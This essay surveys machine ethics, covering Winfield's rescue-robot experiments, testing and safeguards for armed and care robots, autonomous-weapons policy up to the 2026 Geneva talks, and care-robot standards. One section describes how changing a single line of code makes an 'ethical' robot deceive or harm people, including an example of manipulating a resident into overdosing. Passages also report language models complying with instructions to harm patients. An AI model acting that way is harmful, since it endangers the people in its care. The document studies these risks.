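Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, tested a small wheeled robot that predicts what will happen to others as well as to itself. The robot had to cross an arena containing a virtual hole 60 cm square. A second robot, playing a human who could not see the hole, drove straight at it.

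Twice a second, a simulator predicted the results of about 30 possible actions over the next ten seconds. The robot normally chose among actions that were safe for itself, but if its choice affected the human's safety, it chose the action safest for the human. In the worked example, a collision has a danger score of 4 and a fall into the hole has a score of 10, so the robot should drive into the human's path.

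With one human to rescue, played by a second robot, the robot succeeded every time by getting close enough to trigger the second robot's collision avoidance. Winfield and colleagues describe these runs only as "a number of experiments". If there were ten runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent.

The team then added a second human at the same distance from the hole. Winfield (2014) gives the results of 33 runs in a blog post with the same title as the paper.

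| Humans rescued | Runs |
|---|---|
| Neither | 14 |
| One | 16 |
| Both | 3 |

In the 14 runs without a rescue, the robot had time to save one of the two humans. Videos showed that it started towards one, detected that the other was also in danger, and kept changing direction until it was too late to reach either. Each change followed from the latest prediction, but together the changes wasted the time it had. A test that scored the robot's decisions one at a time could have missed this fault.

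Winfield had left out a rule for choosing between the two, partly because he thought ethicists should write it. A reader of his blog pointed out that when two choices are equally bad, the robots in Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn* pick one at random and stick to it. A care robot with two residents calling for help would need a similar rule, with an exception if one of them suddenly got much worse.

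The experiment was also simple. The team told the robot where the hole was, a camera system tracked everyone's position, and the robot's built-in model of the arena could not respond to changes. In *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (2017), Amanda Sharkey concluded that robots like this one work only in very limited settings. She also objected to calling them ethical when much of what they do is closer to ordinary safety.

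Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the decision software in a simpler world, a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. They checked an extended version of the software without the grid, using four possible actions and every combination of four outcomes for each. They proved that it followed the intended priorities, so it would choose an action that let a human fall only if all the other actions did too.

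They also calculated that, on the grid, the first human would never fall but the second would fall with a probability of 0.71875. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner, because this was the closest it could safely get to its goal. By the time the second human was in danger, the hole was between that human and the robot.

The software had correctly chosen the best action available at each moment, but it looked only one action ahead, so it did not avoid moves that would leave it with no good options later. A care robot could make the same mistake by starting to charge its battery at the far end of the building just before a resident usually gets up. The system also judged an outcome equally bad in every context. Dennis and colleagues thought this made it too simple for homes, where privacy may conflict with reporting a problem.

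### Turning the robot against people

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) used a similar design in a game with two humanoid robots. One played a human who had to choose between two buttons. The other had information about which button was correct, and could do nothing, go to either button, or point to either one. Its software scored each action by the predicted results.

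| Version | What the software maximises | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's result | Pointed to the correct button when the human was heading for the wrong one |
| Competitive | Its own result | Went to the correct button itself |
| Aggressive | The opposite of the human's result | Pointed to the wrong button when the human was heading for the correct one |

The three versions differed by one line of code. The paper's three repetitions for each starting choice are enough to show that the change is possible, but not how often someone would make it or whether it would be as easy in a robot run by a large language model.

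A robot that can predict what will help someone can also be used to harm her. If a care robot can predict which reminder a resident is most likely to act on, someone who changed its goal could use that reminder to get her to take a second dose of her medicine. Similarly, an armed robot's software for finding the attack with the fewest civilian deaths could be changed to find the one with the most.

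A safety test therefore applies only to the version that was tested. Vanderelst and Winfield consider making each robot confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and disabling it if the check fails, but they doubt that this would stop a determined attacker. With such a check, jamming could also disarm a drone that was protecting people, and an internet failure could disable a care robot when a resident needed it to call for help. The care robot should at least have an alarm that works without the server.

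### Tests of armed robots and care robots since 2025

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises testers to try to make a system fail, and to use extensive simulation alongside live tests. It also recommends certifying systems for particular tasks and using runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches the system while it operates and can switch it to a safer mode. The guidebook warns that requirements for a system's behaviour are often too vague to test. "Act humanely" would be too vague, for example, but a tester can stage a situation to check "stop the attack if a person raises both hands". The guidebook also warns that opaque AI components may behave unpredictably in situations nobody has tried.

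In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) likewise want the Pentagon to treat testing as a process that starts at the beginning of a system's life rather than as a single event. This suits a weapon whose enemy keeps adapting, but it makes it less clear when the weapon has passed.

Testing has gone furthest on skills that are easy to measure. Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026) reports that military vehicles drove themselves at useful speeds over rough ground without GPS or mapped routes. This is progress with unfamiliar terrain, but the tests were about driving, and a vehicle that can cross unmapped ground may still misjudge the people it meets there.

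DARPA's ASIMOV programme is also trying to measure moral conduct. Its teams are building software that generates many variations of a military scenario with increasing ethical difficulty. When DARPA announced the contracts, the programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

Recent tests of care robots have been short or simulated. Nakao and Takemoto's hospital test scored written plans, AIREC lifted a mannequin, and Google DeepMind's latest benchmark lacks timed faults. None followed a robot and a resident through months of decline. Researchers could begin with actors or volunteers and introduce faults, such as a blocked camera, a visitor who gives false instructions, or a voice that gets quieter from one session to the next. Arkin described a similarly cautious order in an interview with Weng. His group was trying its Parkinson's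 mediator with people aged 50 or older before involving patients.

### What the safeguards cost

Since no test can cover every situation, designers also need to limit the harm a robot can do in a new one. They can restrict it to an operating envelope, a stated range of places, tasks and conditions in which it is allowed to act. They can also program it to ask a human when it is unsure and to record its decisions, and they can deploy it in stages.

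| Safeguard | Cost in war | Cost in care |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow operating envelope | The enemy can stay just outside it | A resident may lose help as her needs grow |
| Asking a human | Delay, and a radio signal the enemy can jam or trace | Interruptions for staff and residents |
| Recording decisions | A captured drone may reveal tactics | Less privacy, especially in bedrooms and bathrooms |
| Staged release | Some troops go without the system, and the enemy has time to study it | Some residents wait longer for help, and the first users bear more of the risk |

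An operating envelope works only if the robot can tell when it is outside the envelope. A drone can use a map to tell that it has crossed a boundary, but not that refugees have entered the area since morning. A care robot approved only for residents who can make their own decisions would have to notice when a resident's dementia had progressed too far for them to do so. It would be safer for staff to review residents' ability to make decisions regularly, and to arrange other help before withdrawing the robot.

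Asking a human has a similar weakness, because a robot that is confidently wrong won't ask. Making it ask more often catches more mistakes but takes more time. If the home's robot queried 10 per cent of its 200 daily reminders and each query took a nurse three minutes, the queries would take an hour a day. A drone operator may have only seconds to answer, so the drone should hold fire if no reply comes. A care robot that gets no answer about a possible fall should call someone else.

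Records of a robot's decisions can prevent a failure from recurring, though they don't prevent the first one. To be useful, they must include the times the robot decided to do nothing, since it may have missed a fall or wrongly spared a target. A care home could keep a short written log of most decisions and, with the resident's agreement, save video only from around the time of an alarm. An army could encrypt a drone's records, although investigators would lose them if the drone was destroyed before it sent them.

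Staged release limits how many people a hidden fault can affect. Salako and Muhammad describe research on driverless cars in which each period of safe operation justifies a somewhat larger deployment. Suppose a care robot has handled 3,000 reminders without a failure. At the highest failure rate consistent with that record, another 300 reminders would produce 0.3 failures on average, and another 3,000 would produce three. Reaching a total of 300,000 reminders would take 49 stages if the total grew by a tenth each time, or seven if it doubled. The slower plan exposes fewer people to a hidden fault at each stage, but it makes more residents wait for a robot that may be safe.

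The first residents cared for by robots can agree to take part and can withdraw later. Civilians near the first armed drones can do neither, so an army should first use the drones where it has good reason to expect no civilians, such as against ships in open water. If the drones behave well there, the army would be justified in using them more widely at sea, but it would still know little about how they would behave in a town.

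Software updates complicate testing because a new version may fail where the old one did not. A care home can keep using the old version while testers check the new one. But if an enemy has just learned to fool an army's drones, the army may have to choose between a version with a known weakness and one that nobody has tested properly.

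## Which decisions to withhold from robots

An army that trusts neither version of its drones' software can also keep the drones out of combat. Some ethicists would restrict robots much more widely. They think people should keep any task that calls for moral judgement, and engineers should stop trying to build that judgement into robots.

### The reasons for building moral machines

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) make the fullest version of this case in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. They examine the reasons machine ethicists give for their work and reject all of them. They define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons about right and wrong, beyond questions of safety, without live human input.

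Some machine ethicists say that robots with moral programming are inevitable because robots are already entering hospitals, care homes and armies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can work in a morally sensitive place without having a moral role. A therapy dog visits care home residents, and its trainers make sure it is safe, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, passes its findings to an operator, who decides what to do.

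Designers can choose whether to withhold a moral decision from a robot, but each option has drawbacks. Taking the decision away from the robot gives it to a person, who may have to make it earlier and with less information. For example, when a resident refuses a pill, her eldercare robot will do something next, even if it only rolls away. Designers could remove its moral role by making it report every refusal to a nurse. But they would then have decided in advance, for every resident, that informing the nurse matters more than her privacy.

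Another reason given for building moral robots is to prevent harm. The computer scientist Matthias Scheutz argued that the only way to minimise harm is to build robots that can detect and resolve morally charged situations as people do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that lawnmowers and blenders can also hurt people, and that we manage such risks by fitting guards and by keeping dangerous machines out of some places, such as chainsaws out of daycare centres. They argue that machine ethicists who only want to prevent injuries should call their robots safe, because calling a robot moral encourages people to believe that it cares about them.

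A lawnmower's blade is dangerous to everyone in the same way, so a guard can protect against it. But lifting a woman out of bed, however smoothly, helps her if she wants to get up and wrongs her if she has said no. A lifting robot therefore has to respond to her wishes as well as keep her safe. It may not need to reason about ethics, though, since a simple rule to stop when she says no would cover most cases.

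Machine ethicists also say that robots are becoming too complex for engineers to predict, so they need moral abilities to handle surprises. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where such robots work. Nobody knows which move the Go program AlphaGo will make next, but it can only place stones on a board. A home is harder to restrict than a board game, but designers can also limit what the robot can physically do. A tabletop companion robot without arms can still give bad advice, but it can't lift a person and drop them.

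Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask what the public is supposed to trust. If it is the algorithm, it has to be open to scrutiny. If it is the designers, they need a code of conduct, and if it is the way they built the robot, the robot needs certification. They also find it inconsistent to call robots unpredictable and then ask people to trust them. But a robot can be unpredictable in some ways and not in others. A resident may not mind if the robot words its reminders differently every day, as long as it always reports a missed insulin injection.

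Some researchers want robots to refuse immoral requests. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether a robot should fetch an elderly person a fourth glass of wine, and think the answer is unclear. In another example, a couple are drinking at home and the man becomes violent. The woman runs to her car, but its breathalyser detects alcohol and the engine won't start. This example is a good warning about machines that overrule people, but the breathalyser is a simple safety feature of the kind van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend, not a moral machine. It fails because it cannot take the woman's reasons into account.

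Some machine ethicists expect robots to reason about morality better than people do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that there is no agreed standard for judging this. They add that people who hand moral decisions to machines may lose the skill of making them. The Andersons can answer the first objection, because they would let machines act only where ethicists agree. So can Arkin, whose case for armed robots depends on better compliance with existing law, not on new moral truths. The second objection is harder to answer, because a nurse who sees residents only when a robot calls her will get less practice at noticing that someone is unwell.

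Van Wynsberghe and Robbins call for a moratorium on selling robots marketed as having ethical reasoning skills. The Andersons, Winfield and other machine ethicists published replies in 2019. The moratorium would mainly affect advertising, since a company could sell the same robot as "safe". It would also not cover most of today's language-model robots, whose makers seldom advertise moral reasoning even though the models make choices that affect people's welfare.

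### Where a robot needs moral competence

Amanda Sharkey reached a similar conclusion after reviewing what researchers had built by 2017. Besides Winfield's rescuing robot, Arkin's governor and the Andersons' reminder robot, she found one working attempt to teach a machine morality through stories. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison asked people online to write about fetching a drug from a pharmacy. Their software turned the stories into a map of acceptable steps, then rewarded a simulated agent for each action on the map and penalised it for any other. The agent learned to get the drug legitimately instead of stealing it, but its training covered only that errand.

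Given such modest results, Sharkey thought researchers could keep trying to build ethical robots, or people could keep robots out of roles that need moral competence. She thought the first option would at least improve our understanding of ethics, but considered the second more responsible. Her finding that these systems work only in narrow settings is dated, because language models can discuss almost any situation. But her reason for caution remains, because the models in Nakao and Takemoto's hospital test often complied with instructions to harm patients.

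The philosopher Wendell Wallach argued that engineers should build moral machines and test them to find out what they lack. Sharkey replied that developers would rather show off a robot's strengths than look for its limits, and that many limits are obvious without a test. She is right that nobody needs to leave children with a robot nanny for months to find out whether they suffer. But tests by outsiders can still reveal weaknesses that nobody would have guessed. Some language models, for example, refused to stab a doll but would put a screwdriver in a toaster.

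Sharkey holds that a role calls for moral competence when it involves ambiguous situations that have no single correct answer and require an understanding of the people involved. A robot carer therefore needs moral competence, unlike a cash machine or an aircraft's autopilot. A robot bartender might need it too, to decide when a customer has had enough to drink.

Applied strictly, this test would exclude robots from almost any job that involves talking to people. It becomes more useful if designers also ask how bad a mistake would be and whether someone could correct it. If the robot bartender wrongly refuses a drink, the customer can complain to the manager, but a resident whom a robot wrongly classes as incompetent may find that nobody listens to her complaint.

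### Who answers for a wrongful attack

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would cost too much. Someone ought to answer for their deaths, but Sparrow thought that nobody fairly could:

- The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose the wrong target. The more it learns for itself, the less its choices are theirs.
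- The commander sent it on the mission but could not predict or control this attack.
- The aircraft cannot suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless.

A responsibility gap arises when no one can be held responsible for what a robot does. Sparrow argued that fighting justly requires someone to be responsible for deaths in war, so armies should not use weapons that leave such a gap.

In 2016, the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller gave a strong reply based on how engineers treat risk. Suppose a government approves a drone on evidence that no more than one in 1,000 of its attacks will be wrongful. It should then expect up to about ten wrongful attacks in 10,000, and perhaps nobody is to blame for those, just as nobody may be to blame when a well-built bridge collapses in an exceptional storm. But if investigators find 60, somebody probably tested the drone badly or sent it where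 it should not have gone, and the investigators can look for that person.

This explains much of what seemed mysterious, but people who cross a bridge benefit from it, whereas the drone's victims may have gained nothing from its use. A government that accepted ten wrongful attacks in advance owes the families an explanation and compensation, even if no individual deserves punishment. Arkin's responsibility advisor could help by recording who accepted the risk, but it would be unfair to make a commander sign for an error rate that nobody had told him about.

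Blame is easiest to assign for crude weapons such as the swarm near Chasiv Yar, which reportedly attacked everyone in an area that a person had chosen. It is harder to assign when a weapon makes finer choices that its users did not expect.

### Death by target profile

Others object to autonomous weapons even when someone can be held responsible for them. Christof Heyns, then a UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that robots should not make lethal decisions because they lack human judgement and an understanding of people's intentions. Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer who campaigns against such weapons, said a robot could not understand the value of the life it took. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2022), which promotes the laws of war, objected on ethical grounds to replacing human decisions about life and death with sensors and software. On this view, the weapon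 violates a person's dignity because it kills him for matching a pattern, without anyone considering whether he should die.

But an artillery crew may kill people it never sees, and a soldier who kills out of hatred hardly respects his victim's dignity. Someone living near the fighting would also have good reason to prefer machines if they made fewer deadly mistakes than soldiers. Amanda Sharkey, who opposes autonomous weapons, warned in 2019 against relying too heavily on arguments about dignity.

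The dignity objection is most convincing when a person would otherwise have looked at the target and might have held back, as Orwell did. Replacing that person with a robot removes a chance of mercy, which can save a life as well as show respect. An anti-ship missile removes no such chance, because its users never see the faces of the ship's crew. The objection is therefore a better argument for keeping people in charge of close-range attacks on individuals than for banning every autonomous weapon.

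### The rules on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon set American policy in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The directive requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. Some supervised defensive systems, such as guns that protect a ship from missiles, are exempt from these reviews if they do not select people as targets. The directive also requires realistic testing to check that weapons are reliable.

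The ICRC wants a treaty with firmer limits. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. The definition covers landmines, because whoever steps on one sets it off, but not drones that only lock on to a target their operator has chosen. It therefore excludes much of the machine vision in use in Ukraine.

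Under the ICRC's reading of existing law, a commander who activates such a weapon must make sure that any strike it could make, anywhere in the area while it is active, would be lawful. This is feasible for a weapon that attacks warships in open sea for an hour, but close to impossible for one that attacks fighters in a town, because a fighter may surrender or a family may arrive after the commander has made the assessment.

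The ICRC therefore proposes to ban weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and weapons that target people directly. It would limit the targets, area, duration and scale of use of other autonomous weapons, and allow them only where no civilians are present and a human supervisor can intervene. The robot clearing a building in Arkin's example would be illegal under these rules, however good its governor was, but a missile that homes in on radar could remain legal.

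The paper sets aside accountability and ethics, so its case for banning anti-personnel weapons doesn't depend on Sparrow's responsibility gap or on dignity. Someone who rejects both arguments could still accept the ban because a person's legal status can change faster than a commander can reassess it. The ban's weakness is that it would remain in force even if machines became better than soldiers at recognising surrender. The ICRC answers that states have done the most good when they banned a weapon before it spread, as they did with blinding lasers.

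### The Geneva conference

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of weapon. A group of experts had a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (CCW, 2025). The group's draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), provisionally described the weapons as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript.

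In November the member states met in Geneva to decide what to do next. Most wanted to negotiate a binding agreement. The legal news service Jurist reports that campaigners counted 98 states that supported this or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. Because the convention works by consensus, either country could block a decision.

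*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft text became weaker on the last night. At about two in the morning, it still told states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

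The conference ended on 21 November with a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide whether the instrument will be binding only after drafting it. The Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a significant step forward in a release that appears in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) said the effort had stalled.

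The Swiss have a point, because the experts must now draft an instrument, not just its elements. But any state can still block the result, and even a finished text might bind nobody. Stanciuc (2026) likewise reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the talks will run until 2028 without a mandate for a treaty. Three days after the conference, ICRC president Spoljaric addressed the UN Security Council. In the title of her statement, *ICRC president* (2026), she says that no weapon should put fighting "beyond the limits of human control".

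### What care robots might take away

Critics of care robots also want to limit what the robots do, but they worry less about a single terrible decision than about old people gradually losing human contact. Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that robots cannot give old people the concern and companionship they need, and that managers would use robots to save on staff. Even a cleaning robot could reduce that companionship if it replaced a cleaner who stopped to chat.

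In *Granny and the robots* (2012), Noel and Amanda Sharkey listed less human contact among their main concerns about eldercare robots. They feared that people would lose control over their lives, for example if a robot stopped them from doing anything it classed as dangerous. Robots that lifted or moved people without consulting them could make those people feel like objects. But the Sharkeys also thought that robots, introduced carefully, could make old people less dependent and give them more chances to meet others. For example, a woman has more control over her day if a robot can help her get to the toilet without waiting for a carer.

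The evidence on staffing is better than the Sparrows feared. Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka studied Japanese nursing homes in 2021, using regional differences in robot subsidies to isolate the robots' effect. Homes that adopted robots employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts, and had less difficulty keeping staff. But the study did not measure how long anyone spent talking to residents. The anthropologist James Wright, who observed robots in a Japanese care home, found that they tended to create extra work for staff. The staff soon stopped using a lifting machine, partly because it was awkward to move between rooms.

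Trials of Paro, the robotic seal, give some evidence about whether robots can provide company. In New Zealand, Hayley Robinson and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 40 residents to sessions with Paro or to other activities. Over twelve weeks, loneliness fell in the Paro group compared with the others. In Australia, Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) ran a trial with 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes. Residents given Paro looked at it and talked to it more than residents given the same seal with its robotic features switched off. Paro also gave residents slightly more pleasure than usual care did, but on some measures it did no better than the switched-off seal.

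These trials added a robot to residents' ordinary care, so they don't show what happens when a robot replaces a visitor or nurse. The Sparrows feared this kind of replacement, but a trial that took away human company to test its effects would be hard to justify.

Older people's preferences suggest which tasks to withhold from robots. Cory-Ann Smarr and colleagues (2014) asked 21 older Americans who lived independently which tasks they would give a robot. They tended to prefer a robot for housework, fetching objects and managing information, and a person for leisure activities and personal care such as bathing. In a 2017 Pew survey of American adults of all ages, 59 per cent said they would not want a robot caregiver for themselves or a relative, and 64 per cent thought such robots would make older people feel lonelier. Neither group had lived with a robot caregiver, so their answers support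 letting each resident choose, as Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe proposed, more than they support keeping robots out of personal care altogether.

### Safety standards for care robots

The main international standard for care robots is ISO 13482, from 2014. It covers robots that fetch things, support a person's movements or carry people, and excludes military robots and medical devices. Manufacturers must assess hazards such as collisions, battery faults, unstable loads and wrong decisions by the robot. Wrong decisions matter under the standard because they could injure someone. It has no rule on when a robot should accept a person's refusal or whom the robot may tell about it.

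Under BS 8611, a voluntary British guide first published in 2016, designers should consider ethical hazards, including deception and loss of privacy. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age or disability to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A companion robot that frightened a confused man into buying things might break this law, but one that reminded him every five minutes to take a pill probably would not.

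| Document | Legal force | Human control | Moral choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Binds the US military | "Appropriate" human judgement over force | Use must comply with the laws of war |
| ICRC position | A recommendation | Supervision, with a ban on targeting people | Legal judgements stay with people |
| Geneva mandate | Not yet decided | Still to be drafted | Still to be drafted |
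| ISO 13482 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Ways to stop the robot | Only the risk of injury from wrong decisions |
| BS 8611 | Voluntary | People, not robots, are responsible | Lists ethical hazards |
| EU AI Act | Binding in the EU, with military systems excluded | Human oversight of high-risk systems | Bans some harmful manipulation |

Public debate about weapons is therefore mostly about who controls the use of force, while the main standard for care robots mainly covers physical safety, although the American directive also requires weapons to be reliable and the AI Act covers more than injuries. Nothing in the table specifies which decisions about residents a human must make.

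Care regulators could follow the ICRC's approach by banning some uses and restricting the rest. They could prohibit a robot from restraining a resident on its own initiative, hiding medicine in her food or deciding that she is no longer competent. It could still remind her about a pill or call for help, within limits that she or her legal representative had agreed to. If a robot's software determined with high confidence that she should not go out alone, the robot could call a carer but not lock the door.
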